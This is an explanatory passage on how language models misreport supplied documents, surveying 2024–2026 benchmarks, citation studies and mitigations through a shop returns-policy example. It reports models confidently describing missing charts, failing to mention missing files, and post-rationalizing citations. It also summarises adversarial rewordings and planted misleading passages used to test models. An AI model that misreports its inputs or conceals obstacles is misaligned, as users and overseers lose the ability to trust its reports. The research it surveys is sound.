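Unrelated text can lower a model's score for the correct answer even when the text suggests no other answer. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models complete "The capital of Germany is". Putting "Computers are useful" in front lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1, and a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. If no other scores change, a drop of 2.3 cuts the odds of "Berlin" to about a tenth.

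The researchers traced part of the drop in accuracy to a small set of attention heads. When the sentence about computers was added, these heads shifted some of their attention to it from the question, and so contributed less to the right answer. Blocking about ten heads per model, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the irrelevant text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks. The models kept most of the benefit of relevant text, because mostly different heads handle it. The five models Kukreja and colleagues analysed have at most 8 billion parameters, so other models may have more or fewer such heads. In a long handbook, the rules on parking and holidays could interfere with answers about the returns policy in the same way.

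The position of a passage also matters, though less consistently than is often assumed. The 2023 work that made "lost in the middle" a standard phrase found, according to *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026), that models performed best when the relevant information was at the beginning or end of the input, and much worse when it was in the middle.

In *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested nine more recent models by placing a school mathematics problem at the end or in the middle of up to 64,000 tokens of other text. When the other text was problems with worked solutions, MiMo-v2-Flash solved 96% of the test problems at the end and 8% in the middle. Its successor, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, fell only from 100% to 68%, and the newest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu lost at most 4 percentage points. But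 when the surrounding problems had no solutions, these four newer models each lost between 16 and 56 points. Each figure is based on only 50 problems, so small differences are not meaningful.

Among the five older models, 76% of the wrong answers in the middle position matched the answer to one of the surrounding problems, compared with 22% at the end. A model reading a handbook would make the equivalent error if it answered a question about opened equipment with the rule from the clause next to it, and "30 days" could easily come from that clause.

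Someone who asks about a handbook normally puts the question at the end, but Zhang and colleagues moved it into the middle, among dozens of similar questions, so a model could fail because it couldn't tell which one to answer. Adding a second copy of the question at the end brought all nine models back to within 4 points of their normal accuracy in prompts of 8,000 tokens.

Other recent results also vary with the task. In *MGAL* (2026), accuracy was lowest in the middle when models had to fill in missing words or paragraphs, but most models did best there when filling in a missing sentence. *MGAL* attributes the sentence result to shallow cues such as shared words rather than good use of the middle. *Layer-wise Positional Bias in Short-Context Language Modeling* (2026) cites work in which position made only a marginal difference in practical retrieval systems, where distracting passages can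 appear anywhere.

*Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) argues mathematically that the weakness is a "structural inevitability" of deep transformers, present before any training. In a small Qwen model, the dip became relatively deeper during training. The argument is hard to reconcile with the newer models that showed no drop in one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, unless it concerns only a starting tendency. The paper leaves open whether training designed to overcome the weakness could succeed. Some models are probably still more likely to misreport a passage in the middle of a file, but a user can't assume that an error came from there.

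### The file is missing or unreadable

Sometimes the document never reaches the model, for example because an upload fails or the software extracts no text from a scan. If a user asks about a returns policy that was lost this way, the context window contains the question and perhaps a file name, but not the policy. A model that answers anyway has to rely on what it learned in training and on hints in the question.

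In 2025, OpenAI tested whether models would still answer questions about charts after the images were removed. Its o3 model answered confidently in most cases, while GPT-5 did so much less often. Because the charts were missing, these answers were confident reports of material the models had never received.

The problem persisted in November 2026, when OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra failed to mention obstacles, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did in two of the company's tests. A model could fail to mention a missing file without inventing its contents, by doing the rest of the task properly. The comparison also doesn't identify a cause, since the two models differ in many ways. One plausible contributor is a scoring rule that gives "I don't know" no more credit than a wrong answer.

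Missing text is harder to notice when the rest of the file is readable. In the audit of OpenAI's quantum games theorem, for example, a bar vanished from a formula. Suppose the first word of the returns policy similarly disappears at a page break, so the model receives "equipment may be returned within 30 days of delivery". Replying that any equipment can be returned would be a fair reading of that sentence, although the next sentence, on exchanging opened equipment, should still raise a doubt. Only someone who compares the extracted text with the original file would find the missing word.

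### The question supplies the answer

A customer might ask, "What's the deadline for returning a printer I've opened?" The question presupposes a deadline, but the policy gives customers no right to return opened equipment. A good answer has to reject that premise before giving any date. The easy reply is "30 days", because that is the only return deadline in the document.

BrokenMath showed a similar weakness in mathematics, where models often "proved" a false theorem because the user had asked for a proof. The closest test for documents is FaithEval's set of unanswerable questions, each of which implies that the passage contains an answer. Neither experiment isolates the effect of a presupposition in a question about a document. To do that, researchers would have to ask about the same policy twice, once with "What is the deadline?" and once with "Is there a deadline?"

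Wording can also matter when the question contains no false premise. Fouilhé and colleagues found that changing only the form of the question changed how often models answered from memory by up to 95 percentage points. The largest change was in Qwen3-14B, when they replaced a plain question with an unfinished sentence that began "Of course, the capital of".

Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, tested more natural rewordings. They kept the document fixed and used software to search for rewordings of the question that kept its meaning but led to an unfaithful answer. A language model checked that the original and reworded questions implied each other. In the table, a "flip" is a change from a faithful answer under the original wording to an unfaithful one under the equivalent wording. The figures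 are for one search method that uses only the tested model's output.

| Model | Flips, passages that contradict common knowledge | Flips, general questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 47% | 14% |
| GPT-5-nano | 52% | 22% |
| GPT-5-mini | 70% | 24% |
| GPT-5-chat | 57% | 10% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 57% | 40% |

Because the document stayed the same, the experiment shows that wording can cause a model to misreport it. But the rates describe a worst case, and ordinary users would see far fewer flips. A persistent search can make a fairly reliable model look fragile, because a model that goes wrong on one wording in 20 has a 64% chance of failing at least once in 20 independent tries.

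"Unfaithful" also covers refusals and faulty reasoning. Under this search method, 29% of the failures involved faulty reasoning, about 23% involved a refusal or a claim of insufficient information, and only 11% involved unsupported or fabricated content. Another search method could add ambiguity and subtle hints, so its questions may not be fully equivalent to the originals. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they tested mainly smaller models without extended reasoning, and that larger reasoning models may behave differently.

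"Can I return a printer I've opened?" and "Is it possible to send back a printer after opening it?" are equivalent questions about the returns policy, so a reliable model should give them the same answer. "It's fine to send back my opened printer, right?" is slightly different because it also invites agreement.

### The document does not settle the question

The customer may reasonably ask when the shop will pay a refund, but the policy doesn't say. A model that replies "within five days" is filling the gap with a clause common in refund policies, even though it has the full, undamaged text of this one.

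Researchers at Google call a context *sufficient* for a question if it contains everything needed for a definitive answer. The returns policy is sufficient for "Can I return an opened printer?" but not for "When will I get my money?" The researchers found that the large models of the time did well when the context was sufficient, but often answered wrongly instead of declining when it wasn't.

Sorting existing questions by whether their context is sufficient does not isolate the effect of missing information, because the questions with insufficient context may also be harder. FaithEval comes closer to an intervention, because it ensured that the answers were missing from its unanswerable passages. The low scores on these passages show that models of 2024 often failed to recognise or admit that the answer was missing, but not where the invented answers came from. A passage on the right topic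 may have made a guess seem supported, or the model might have made the same guess without a passage.

Partial context can be more misleading than none, because the model may mix invented details with real ones. In the answer "You can return unopened equipment within 30 days, and we pay refunds within five," the return window is correct but the refund time is invented. A customer who checks the return window against the policy may trust the refund time too.

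### Finding the cause of one wrong reply

The "30 days" in the model's original reply doesn't help us choose between these explanations. That number appears in this policy and would also appear in a typical one, so the model could have read it or remembered it.

Changing the return period in the policy to 17 days and asking the question again would test whether the model took the figure from memory or from the policy. If the model still answers "any equipment, within 30 days", the figure probably came from memory, or the edited file never reached the model. If it answers "any equipment, within 17 days", it has used the right sentence but lost the word "unopened". That would fit Sun and colleagues' conclusion that information can reach the model through attention and still be lost before the answer.

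Other changes test the remaining causes. Moving the policy from the handbook into its own prompt removes the problems of retrieval, length and position. Asking a neutral question removes the hint. Each version needs several runs, and more than one change may help because the causes can combine. For example, a long handbook can weaken the effect of the policy's exact words, and a leading question can then be enough to make the model report the usual clause.

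## How often documents are misreported

Changing a policy and asking again can help explain one wrong reply, but to find out how often a model misreports documents, researchers need many documents and a reliable way to tell which replies are wrong. They have two main methods.

The first method starts from real documents. A model summarises them or answers questions about them, and a judge, usually another language model, compares the output with the text. Suppose the shop's assistant replies, "You can return unopened equipment within 30 days, and we pay refunds within five." An evaluator splits this into two claims, and the judge should accept the first and reject the second. This method works on almost any text, but the results depend on the judge. Splitting can also hide errors that come from combining facts, so some tests have the judge read the whole reply at once.

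In the second method, a program first fills a database with invented shops and their return periods, then uses templates to write the policies from that data. If the database has no refund deadline for a shop, any deadline in the reply is certainly invented, and nobody has to judge it. However, template documents are tidier than real ones. Automatic scoring also needs questions with short, definite answers, so it can't grade a free summary. It would detect the missing word "unopened" only if somebody had written a question about opened equipment.

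### Questions the documents cannot answer

In *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, Roig (2026) applied the second method to 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download. Some questions had an answer in the documents. Others were traps that asked about entities that appear nowhere in the documents, or about details missing from a particular document. The *fabrication rate* is the share of traps to which a model gives a specific answer.

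Roig, who works at Kamiwaza AI, ran each model at four temperatures, eight times each. Temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token, and at zero it always picks the most probable one. The table shows the lowest fabrication rate that some of the models reached at any temperature, for each of three input lengths.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
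| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | Not tested |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6.35% | 7.36% | Not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | Not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08% | 38.82% | 43.29% |

GLM 4.5 had the lowest rate of invented answers to trap questions at 32,000 tokens, but its rate nearly tripled at 128,000. At the shortest length, most of the other strong models invented answers to 5% to 7% of these questions, and the median model did so for about 25%. At 200,000 tokens, all eleven models tested had rates above 10%.

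That last result is weaker than it sounds, because the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens were not among the eleven. Length affected some models much more than others. The rates for DeepSeek V3.1 and MiniMax M2 rose by only about a percentage point between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, while GLM 4.6, one of the better models at shorter lengths, invented answers to most of the traps at 200,000.

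Finding facts and refusing to invent them were separate abilities. At 32,000 tokens, GLM 4.5 Air answered 91% of the single-document questions correctly and Llama 3.1 70B answered 90%. On the unanswerable trap questions, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated an answer 3% of the time and Llama 3.1 70B about 50%. The two models would have scored nearly the same on a test with only answerable questions.

Roig concludes that a model's family predicts its fabrication rate better than its size does. Size was a poor predictor among the Llama 3.1 models, where the one with 70 billion parameters fabricated more often than those with 8 billion and 405 billion. But family isn't a reliable predictor either, since the rate rose with each new version of GLM, from about 1% for 4.5 to about 7% for 4.6 and about 16% for 4.7.

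Many developers set the temperature to zero to get factual answers, but Roig argues against doing this by default. Across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware, the fabrication rate was lowest at zero in 42 and at one of three higher settings in 48. If temperature made no difference, zero would have had the lowest rate in about a quarter of the combinations, or 22 or 23. It had the lowest rate in nearly twice that many, so zero looks like a reasonable first choice for avoiding fabrication, though it is often not the best.

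A better reason to avoid temperature zero on long inputs is that a model that always picks the most probable token can get stuck repeating itself. At 128,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B kept generating text until it hit the output limit in 14% of its responses at temperature zero, compared with 2% at temperature one.

The fabrication rate applies only to questions that the documents don't answer. If one customer question in 20 is of this kind, a model with a 25% fabrication rate gives invented answers to 1.25% of all questions. Roig's documents were all in English and made from templates, and the study covers only models available at the end of 2025.

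### Leading closed models

Roig tested no closed models, such as the leading ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 93.8% on a test of how it behaves when context is missing, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a digest of Anthropic's report on the model. The best earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored 80.8%, so failures fell by about two thirds in a few months. But these scores come from a different test, so they don't tell us how Mythos Preview would have done on Roig's traps.

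The best-known test of closed models on supplied documents is Google's FACTS Grounding. It has 1,719 prompts, each with a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that needs a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. An answer passes if the document supports every claim that needs support and the answer properly addresses the request. Without the second condition, a model could score well with short, vague answers.

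In *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro came first on this test with 74.2%. GPT-5 scored 69.6%, Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, Claude 4.5 Opus 62.1% and GPT-5.1 50.0%. As with the GLM models, some newer versions scored lower than older ones.

The results don't establish that Gemini 2.5 Pro misreported a quarter of the documents, because two language models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, decided which answers passed. Cheng and colleagues compared these judges' verdicts with people's and found many mistakes. The published figures imply that people had marked 68 of 320 answers as ungrounded, meaning that the document didn't support something in them. The Gemini judge flagged 75 answers, but only 33 of those were among the 68. The GPT-5 judge flagged 115, of which 46 were among the 68. More than half of each judge's flags were therefore false alarms, and the Gemini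 judge missed 35 of the ungrounded answers, while the GPT-5 judge missed 22.

The effect on a model's score is easy to work out. Let $h$ be the true share of ungrounded answers, $t$ the share of those that the judge flags, and $f$ the share of sound answers that it flags by mistake. The judge then reports an error rate of

$$h\,t + (1-h)\,f.$$

For a model that never misreports anything, $h$ is zero and the reported rate is $f$. In the check against people, $f$ was about 17% for the Gemini judge and 27% for GPT-5. If we average the two, a perfect model would score about 78%, not far above Gemini 2.5 Pro's 74.2%. This ceiling is approximate, because the leaderboard answers may be easier or harder to judge than those 320, and the people may have made mistakes too. Still, the best models could be much closer to perfect on this test than their scores suggest.

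Changing the judges can also change the scores a lot. Google DeepMind (2024) released the first version of the test with three older models as judges. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8% and Gemini 2.5 Flash at 85.3%. Cheng and colleagues used the same prompts but new judges, with revised instructions for them, and report 74.2% and 69.9%. The preview may have differed a little from the final model, but the new judging is probably the main reason for the drops of 14 and 15 points.

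### Vectara's leaderboards

The company Vectara has published a leaderboard of hallucination rates since 2023. It also sells software that detects and corrects hallucinations, so it benefits if customers believe that the problem is serious and that its detector works. To build the leaderboard, Vectara has each model summarise a set of articles. Its detector, HHEM, then gives every summary a score from 0 to 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as hallucinated. Vectara leaves refusals out of the rate and reports separately how often each model answers.

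Vectara's original test had about 1,000 articles with a median length of 217 words, and by late 2025 the top models had nearly identical hallucination rates on it. Vectara replaced it with a test of more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them complex texts such as technical manuals. Rates rose sharply on the new test. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 3.3%, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10% and Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%.

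Vectara had mostly re-tested models from the old leaderboard, so the increase shows that the test got harder, not that models got worse. Within the new test, rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. The instructions to the models also changed and now include "Do not infer," which is stricter than the usual standard of support, which allows some inferences.

More recent models still have rates of around 10%. CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* (2026) reproduces Vectara's table from May 2026, which lists Gemini 3.1 Pro at 10.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 at 12.0%.

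Vectara has also published evidence of how often detectors disagree with people. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) compared detectors on four sets of summaries that people had labelled. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad summaries a detector flags and the share of good ones it passes, so guessing scores 50%. Every detector averaged below 78%. The public version of HHEM averaged about 66% when it judged whole summaries.

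One of the four sets, FaithBench, contains articles on which detectors had often disagreed. The best existing detector reached only 69% on it. Tamber and colleagues raised this to 84% by giving the judge, OpenAI's o3-mini, human labels for other summaries of the same article. They call the method FaithJudge and run a second leaderboard with it. People must first label summaries of each article, so FaithJudge can't check a reply about a new document.

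A leaderboard can misjudge many summaries and still rank models correctly if its mistakes affect all models about equally. Tamber and colleagues checked this by comparing rankings of ten models, which form 45 pairs, with the ranking from FaithBench's human labels. The original leaderboard reversed 16 pairs, and FaithJudge reversed six. Random ordering would reverse about 22 or 23, so the original leaderboard was only somewhat better than chance. The comparison is a little unfair to the original leaderboard because FaithBench consists of hard cases that HHEM helped select. The new leaderboard also uses the commercial version of HHEM, which may be more accurate.

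### A right answer with the wrong citation

None of these tests would penalise the assistant for correctly saying that the policy excludes custom orders but citing a section 4 that doesn't exist. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures how often models answer correctly but cite the wrong place. It has 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs, which average 41 pages. A model receives images of the pages and must mark the exact paragraph, table or figure that supports its answer.

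The researchers identified the right evidence for each question by covering up one element of the document at a time. If a strong model could no longer answer correctly, they labelled that element crucial. They also discarded any question that a model could answer without the document.

In the table, the first column of figures is the average grade for the answers, converted to a 100-point scale. The second is the percentage of questions for which the model both gave a good answer and cited suitable evidence, so a correct answer with a wrong citation scores zero there.

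| Model | Average answer grade | Good answer with suitable evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The first three models gave answers of nearly the same quality but differed greatly in how often they cited the right evidence. For GPT-5.4, the gap between the columns is 28 points. One column is an average grade and the other is a share, so the gap doesn't mean that 28% of its citations were wrong. A model that earned four marks out of five for every answer and always cited the right evidence would score 80 in the first column and 100% in the second.

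Breaking down the failures gives a better estimate. GPT-5.4 failed on 41% of questions. Ma and colleagues broke down the failures of some models and found that 35% to 52% were good answers that cited the wrong page or element. If GPT-5.4 is in that range, it gave a good answer with a wrong citation on about 14% to 21% of all questions. Carelessly drawn boxes explain only 1% to 5% of the failures. A follow-up paper, *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026), reports the share of correct answers that lack proper evidence, which is more useful than the gap between the columns.

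Models do better when they only have to identify the right page. The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers* reports that the Gemini 3 models found the right page more than 87% of the time, compared with just under 58% for Qwen3-VL-235B.

A citation can also support only part of an answer. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) reviewed 234 answers from Vicuna-13B, a small model of that period. The cited evidence fully supported only 44% of the answers. The most common fault was partial support, which affected 25%. Such errors are easy to miss because a reader who opens the source will find something relevant there.

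### Several rates from the same replies

Suppose the shop's assistant answers 100 questions, and each reply contains ten claims. Twelve of the 1,000 claims, spread over ten replies, have no support in the policy. The error rate is then 1.2% by claim and 10% by reply.

Suppose the policy had no answer to 20 of the questions, and eight of the ten bad replies were invented answers to those 20. The fabrication rate is then eight out of 20, or 40%. If 15 of the other replies are correct but cite the wrong section, 25% of all replies would fail a test that also requires the right citation. The assistant's error rate is 1.2%, 10%, 25% or 40%, depending on what the evaluator counts.

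The published figures differ in the same way:

| Failure rate | Model | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.19% | GLM 4.5 | Roig's trap questions that got a specific answer |
| 13.6% | Gemini 3 Pro | Summaries that Vectara's detector flagged |
| 31.0% | Gemini 3 Pro | Long answers that failed FACTS Grounding |
| 41.0% | GPT-5.4 | CiteVQA questions without both a good answer and suitable evidence |

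Results in the first column can be compared only within one version of one test. GLM 4.5 appears far ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, but they did completely different tasks, and one of Gemini 3 Pro's results is more than twice as bad as another. Even within one version of a test, small differences may mean nothing. On FACTS Grounding, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are 0.6 points apart, but each score has a margin of error of about two points, so the difference doesn't show which is better.

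### Legal research and an airline's fare policy

In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put about 200 legal questions to commercial research tools that retrieve real legal documents before answering. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it was false or "misgrounded", meaning that it cited a source that doesn't support what the answer says. In one case, Westlaw's tool attributed a nonexistent paragraph to the federal bankruptcy rules.

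By this standard, Westlaw's tool hallucinated in about 33% of its answers, and Lexis+ AI and Ask Practical Law AI each did so in about 17%. Lexis+ AI answered about 65% of the questions accurately, but Ask Practical Law AI answered only about 20% accurately because it often gave an incomplete answer or none. The researchers chose difficult questions, some with false premises, so lawyers would probably have seen fewer errors in routine work. The products have also changed since 2024.

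LexisNexis had advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" for its tool. A link can lead to a real case, as promised, even if the case doesn't support the sentence that cites it.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot contradicted a page that it linked to. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the chatbot told Moffatt that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. The linked page, on bereavement travel, said that the airline did not give the reduction after a trip had taken place. Moffatt applied after flying, and the airline refused.

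Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule by following the link. The British Columbia tribunal answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. It held the airline responsible for everything on its site, including the chatbot, and ordered it to pay a total of about 812 Canadian dollars with interest and fees.

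Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked. Moffatt used the chatbot in November 2022, shortly before the release of ChatGPT, so it may not have been a language model. The case is therefore not evidence of how often language models make such errors, but the tribunal's reasoning did not depend on the technology. A shop whose assistant promises returns that its policy excludes could face the same argument, even if the assistant links to the policy.

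## Preventing and catching misreported documents

A link or quotation doesn't prove that a document supports an answer, though many readers assume it does. Air Canada's chatbot linked to the page that contradicted it. A model may also alter a quotation, or quote accurately but irrelevantly, such as by citing the sentence on custom orders for a claim about refunds. Or it may write its answer first and then attach whichever passage looks closest.

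A reader can detect an altered quotation by searching the document for it, and an irrelevant quotation by reading it. But if the model adds a citation after writing its answer, that citation can look exactly like a good one.

### Citations added after the fact

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, use the term *post-rationalization* for when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document to cite. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" this way. The citation is correct if the document states that Berlin is the capital, even though the model didn't use it to find the answer, and wrong if the document is about Berlin's nightlife. They call a citation faithful only if the document supports the statement and also helped to cause it, which requires both source faithfulness and process faithfulness.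 In their experiment, up to 57% of citations were post-rationalized.

In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In one case, the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then copied the words "Heath Ledger plays the" from that answer to the end of a plot summary of a Batman television episode. Asked again, the model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, even though the article about Ledger was still in its context.

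Citations moved to the planted words for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on web text. Khan and Bhuyan also measured how often the model cited the same passage without the planted words. In their main test this rate was zero, because they planted words only in passages that the model had not cited. In another version, they used passages that the model was already citing for a different sentence. The model cited these passages 79% to 90% of the time with the planted words, but even more often without them. Wallat and colleagues had no such control, which makes their 57% harder to interpret.

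Khan and Bhuyan conclude that roughly one citation in seven is unfaithful on questions based on Wikipedia. Their experiment shows only that a few matching words can lead a model to cite a passage in about one case in seven. It doesn't show that the original citation of the Ledger article was wrong, or that the model had ignored that article. They also acknowledge that once the plot summary contains the words of the claim, a model that cites it could just be following the instruction to answer from the passages.

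How a model finds the sentence it cites matters mainly to readers who never check the citation. If the model attaches a passage to every sentence it writes, supported or not, a citation is no evidence that the claim is supported. A reader who has the policy open and can see that the cited sentence supports the claim doesn't need to know how the model found it.

### Quotations before answers

Developers can have the model collect quotations before it writes anything else. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations*, a guide for developers, recommends this for documents of more than 20,000 tokens. In its example, a model reviewing a privacy policy first extracts the exact passages relevant to two data-protection laws, or reports that it found none, and then bases its analysis only on those passages. The guide also describes the reverse order, in which the model drafts a text, looks for a quotation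 to support each claim, and removes any claim without one. This is deliberate post-rationalization, but it can still be useful if the model actually removes the unsupported claims. The guide gives no figures for how well either procedure works.

Software can search the document for each quotation and reject any that doesn't match exactly. It can also insert the quotations itself. The software developer Simon Willison describes a method that Matt Yeung named "deterministic quoting", in which software copies the words from the source so that the model can't change them. Anthropic's *Citations* documents a version of this in which software splits a document into sentences, the model outputs pointers to the sentences it is citing, and the software supplies their text. An earlier version of the guide described the citations as "guaranteed to contain valid pointers". As with the linked citations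 that LexisNexis advertised, this guarantees that the passage exists, but the passage may not support the claim.

This method costs little because splitting the document adds only a few input tokens and Anthropic doesn't charge for the quoted text as output. But the feature can't cite a scan with no extractable text, and developers who want a citation for every value have to check that each value has one. OpenAI's *Citation formatting* likewise tells developers to define what the model may cite and to validate the citations before users see them.

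The published results come from Anthropic (2025), which sells the feature. At launch, it reported that recall was up to 15% higher than with most custom-built systems. One customer, the financial software company Endex, said that "source hallucinations and formatting issues" had fallen from 10% to 0%. That figure combines two problems, so it doesn't show how many quotations were wrong before.

Exact matching also accepts quotations that leave out something important. A model could quote "may be returned within 30 days of delivery" from the equipment policy to support returning an opened printer. Requiring whole sentences would help, because the quotation would have to begin with "Unopened". But the exclusion of custom orders comes two sentences later, so the quotation would still omit it. A model can also quote "at the manager's discretion" accurately and still tell the customer that the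 shop will exchange the printer.

### Instructions to abstain

Developers can also tell a model to decline when the document doesn't contain the answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested this on three small models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters. Each question came with five passages, which contained the answer in one condition and lacked it in another. In a third condition, Setiawan altered one passage to support a wrong answer, for example by changing the singer Tami Lynn's name to Anne Archer.

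Models told to abstain if the passages lacked enough information answered at most 1% of the questions whose answer was missing. Without the instruction, Phi-4-mini had answered 26.7% of them on one dataset. When a passage was misleading, however, models given the instruction still answered 41.6% of the time. The five approaches Setiawan tried produced 2,350 answers to questions with a misleading passage. Of these, 59.6% repeated the planted name or other detail, 4.3% were correct, and the rest were wrong in some other way.

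The instruction also reduced the share of questions that the models answered when the passages did contain the answer, from 91.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half of the answers it eliminated had been correct. A stricter approach compared each answer with the one the model gave without any passages, and abstained if the two conflicted. This reduced the share of misleading questions that the models answered to 13.3%, but it rejected about half of the questions that they could answer correctly from good passages.

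The answer "Anne Archer" names the wrong singer but accurately reports the altered passage, so the misleading passages test whether a model resists false text, not whether it misreports what it reads. The condition with missing answers is a better test of misreporting, and the instruction succeeded there. The instruction could well stop a model from inventing a refund deadline. It would do less to stop a model from misreporting the rule on exchanging opened equipment, because the policy addresses that question and the model has no obvious reason to abstain.

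These results also don't show what large models would do, since Setiawan didn't test any. Large models have more knowledge and might recognise a planted name as false, as GPT-4o seems to have done with many of FaithEval's altered science passages. But Setiawan cites earlier work in which the leading models readily accepted false evidence if it was coherent.

Developers can make the instruction stronger. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* warns that the model may fall back on its training data when the context contradicts real-world facts. It suggests describing the model as "a strictly grounded assistant" that must not use its own knowledge or common sense. This could be too strict for the equipment policy, because concluding that a chair made to order is a custom order takes a little common sense.

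### Favouring words that the document makes more likely

*Context-aware decoding* leaves the instructions alone and changes how the system picks each token. The model computes the probabilities for the next token twice, once with the document and once without it, and the system favours tokens that the document makes more likely. If $c$ is the document, $x$ the question and $y_{<t}$ the text so far, the new probability of a token $y_t$ is

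$$p_{\text{new}}(y_t) \;\propto\; p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t}) \left(\frac{p(y_t \mid c, x, y_{<t})}{p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}\right)^{\alpha}.$$

$\alpha$ sets the strength of the effect, and when it is zero, the model behaves as usual. Suppose the model is about to describe which equipment customers can return, and only two words are possible. The table uses invented probabilities and an $\alpha$ of 1.

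| Next word | With the policy | Without the policy | Weight | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 60% | 90% | 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4 | 20% |
| Unopened | 40% | 10% | 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6 | 80% |

The policy had already moved the model towards "Unopened", but not far enough, and the method extends that shift. It can't help if the policy causes no shift. If the model gives "will be exchanged" 60% and "may be exchanged" 40% with or without the policy, the ratios are all 1 and the probabilities stay the same.

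The method can also overcorrect. A word with a probability of 1% with the policy and 0.01% without it would get a weight of 1, while a word with a probability of 90% in both cases would get only 0.9, so the method would favour the unlikely word. A smaller $\alpha$ or a minimum probability would reduce this risk. The method roughly doubles the computation for each token, and it requires the model's full list of probabilities, which customers of a hosted model usually can't get.

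### Rewarding support during training

A more lasting approach would be to train the model to stick to its sources. Khan and Bhuyan tested whether rewarding correct answers during training is enough to teach this. They compared the original Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had built from it using such rewards. Two of the agents, Search-R1 and ReSearch, produced citations that followed planted words at a rate statistically indistinguishable from the original model's. The third, R-Search, had a higher rate on all four datasets, though only one increase, of 3.0 percentage points, was statistically clear.

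The experiment could only detect changes of about 7 points or more, so a smaller improvement may have gone undetected. The agents had also been trained to search, but here they had to answer from five fixed passages. Still, the result is unsurprising, because the reward never depended on whether the citation was right. Mathematical training that rewards only final answers has the same kind of problem, because a faulty derivation that reaches the right answer can receive full reward.

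Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding their planting test to the reward, so that a model loses points when its citation moves to the planted words. They did not train a model this way, so their work doesn't show how well it would work or how much less helpful it would make the model. The reward would also have to check that the cited passage supports the claim, because a model that always cited the first passage would never move its citation and so never lose points.

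If a model were rewarded only for making claims the source supports, it could earn the reward by giving vague answers or declining to answer. The reward would also have to require that the answer address the request, as FACTS Grounding does. Reports of gains in source faithfulness should also include the share of questions the model still answers. In Setiawan's experiment, adding a single instruction lowered that share by 12 points.

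### Checking the reply sentence by sentence

Developers can also leave the model as it is and check its replies. But a sentence often depends on the ones before it. For example, in the reply "You can't return an opened printer. You may be able to exchange it within 14 days," nobody can check the second sentence without knowing what "it" refers to. In *ContextCheck*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a verifier with 8 billion parameters that reads the document, the sentence and everything before it in the reply, then labels the sentence as supported, unsupported or contradicted.

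On sentences of this kind from summaries of broadcast interviews, ContextCheck had an F1 score of 91.4%, averaged over supported and unsupported sentences. The best competing model of similar size scored 80.1%. On 14 standard datasets, where most claims can be checked on their own, ContextCheck's lead was only 0.7 points (73.5% against 72.8%). The check takes about half a second per sentence on one GPU.

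The 91.4% figure probably overstates accuracy, because Yin and colleagues kept only the test sentences on which four language models agreed about the label, which would have removed many of the hard cases. Even the best verifier's accuracy was only about 45% on sentences that dropped or changed a qualifier, a condition or an emphasis.

Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, evaluated a detector that needs no training. It uses the same comparison as context-aware decoding, but on a finished sentence. A model computes how likely each of the sentence's $n$ tokens is with and without the document, and the detector averages the differences:

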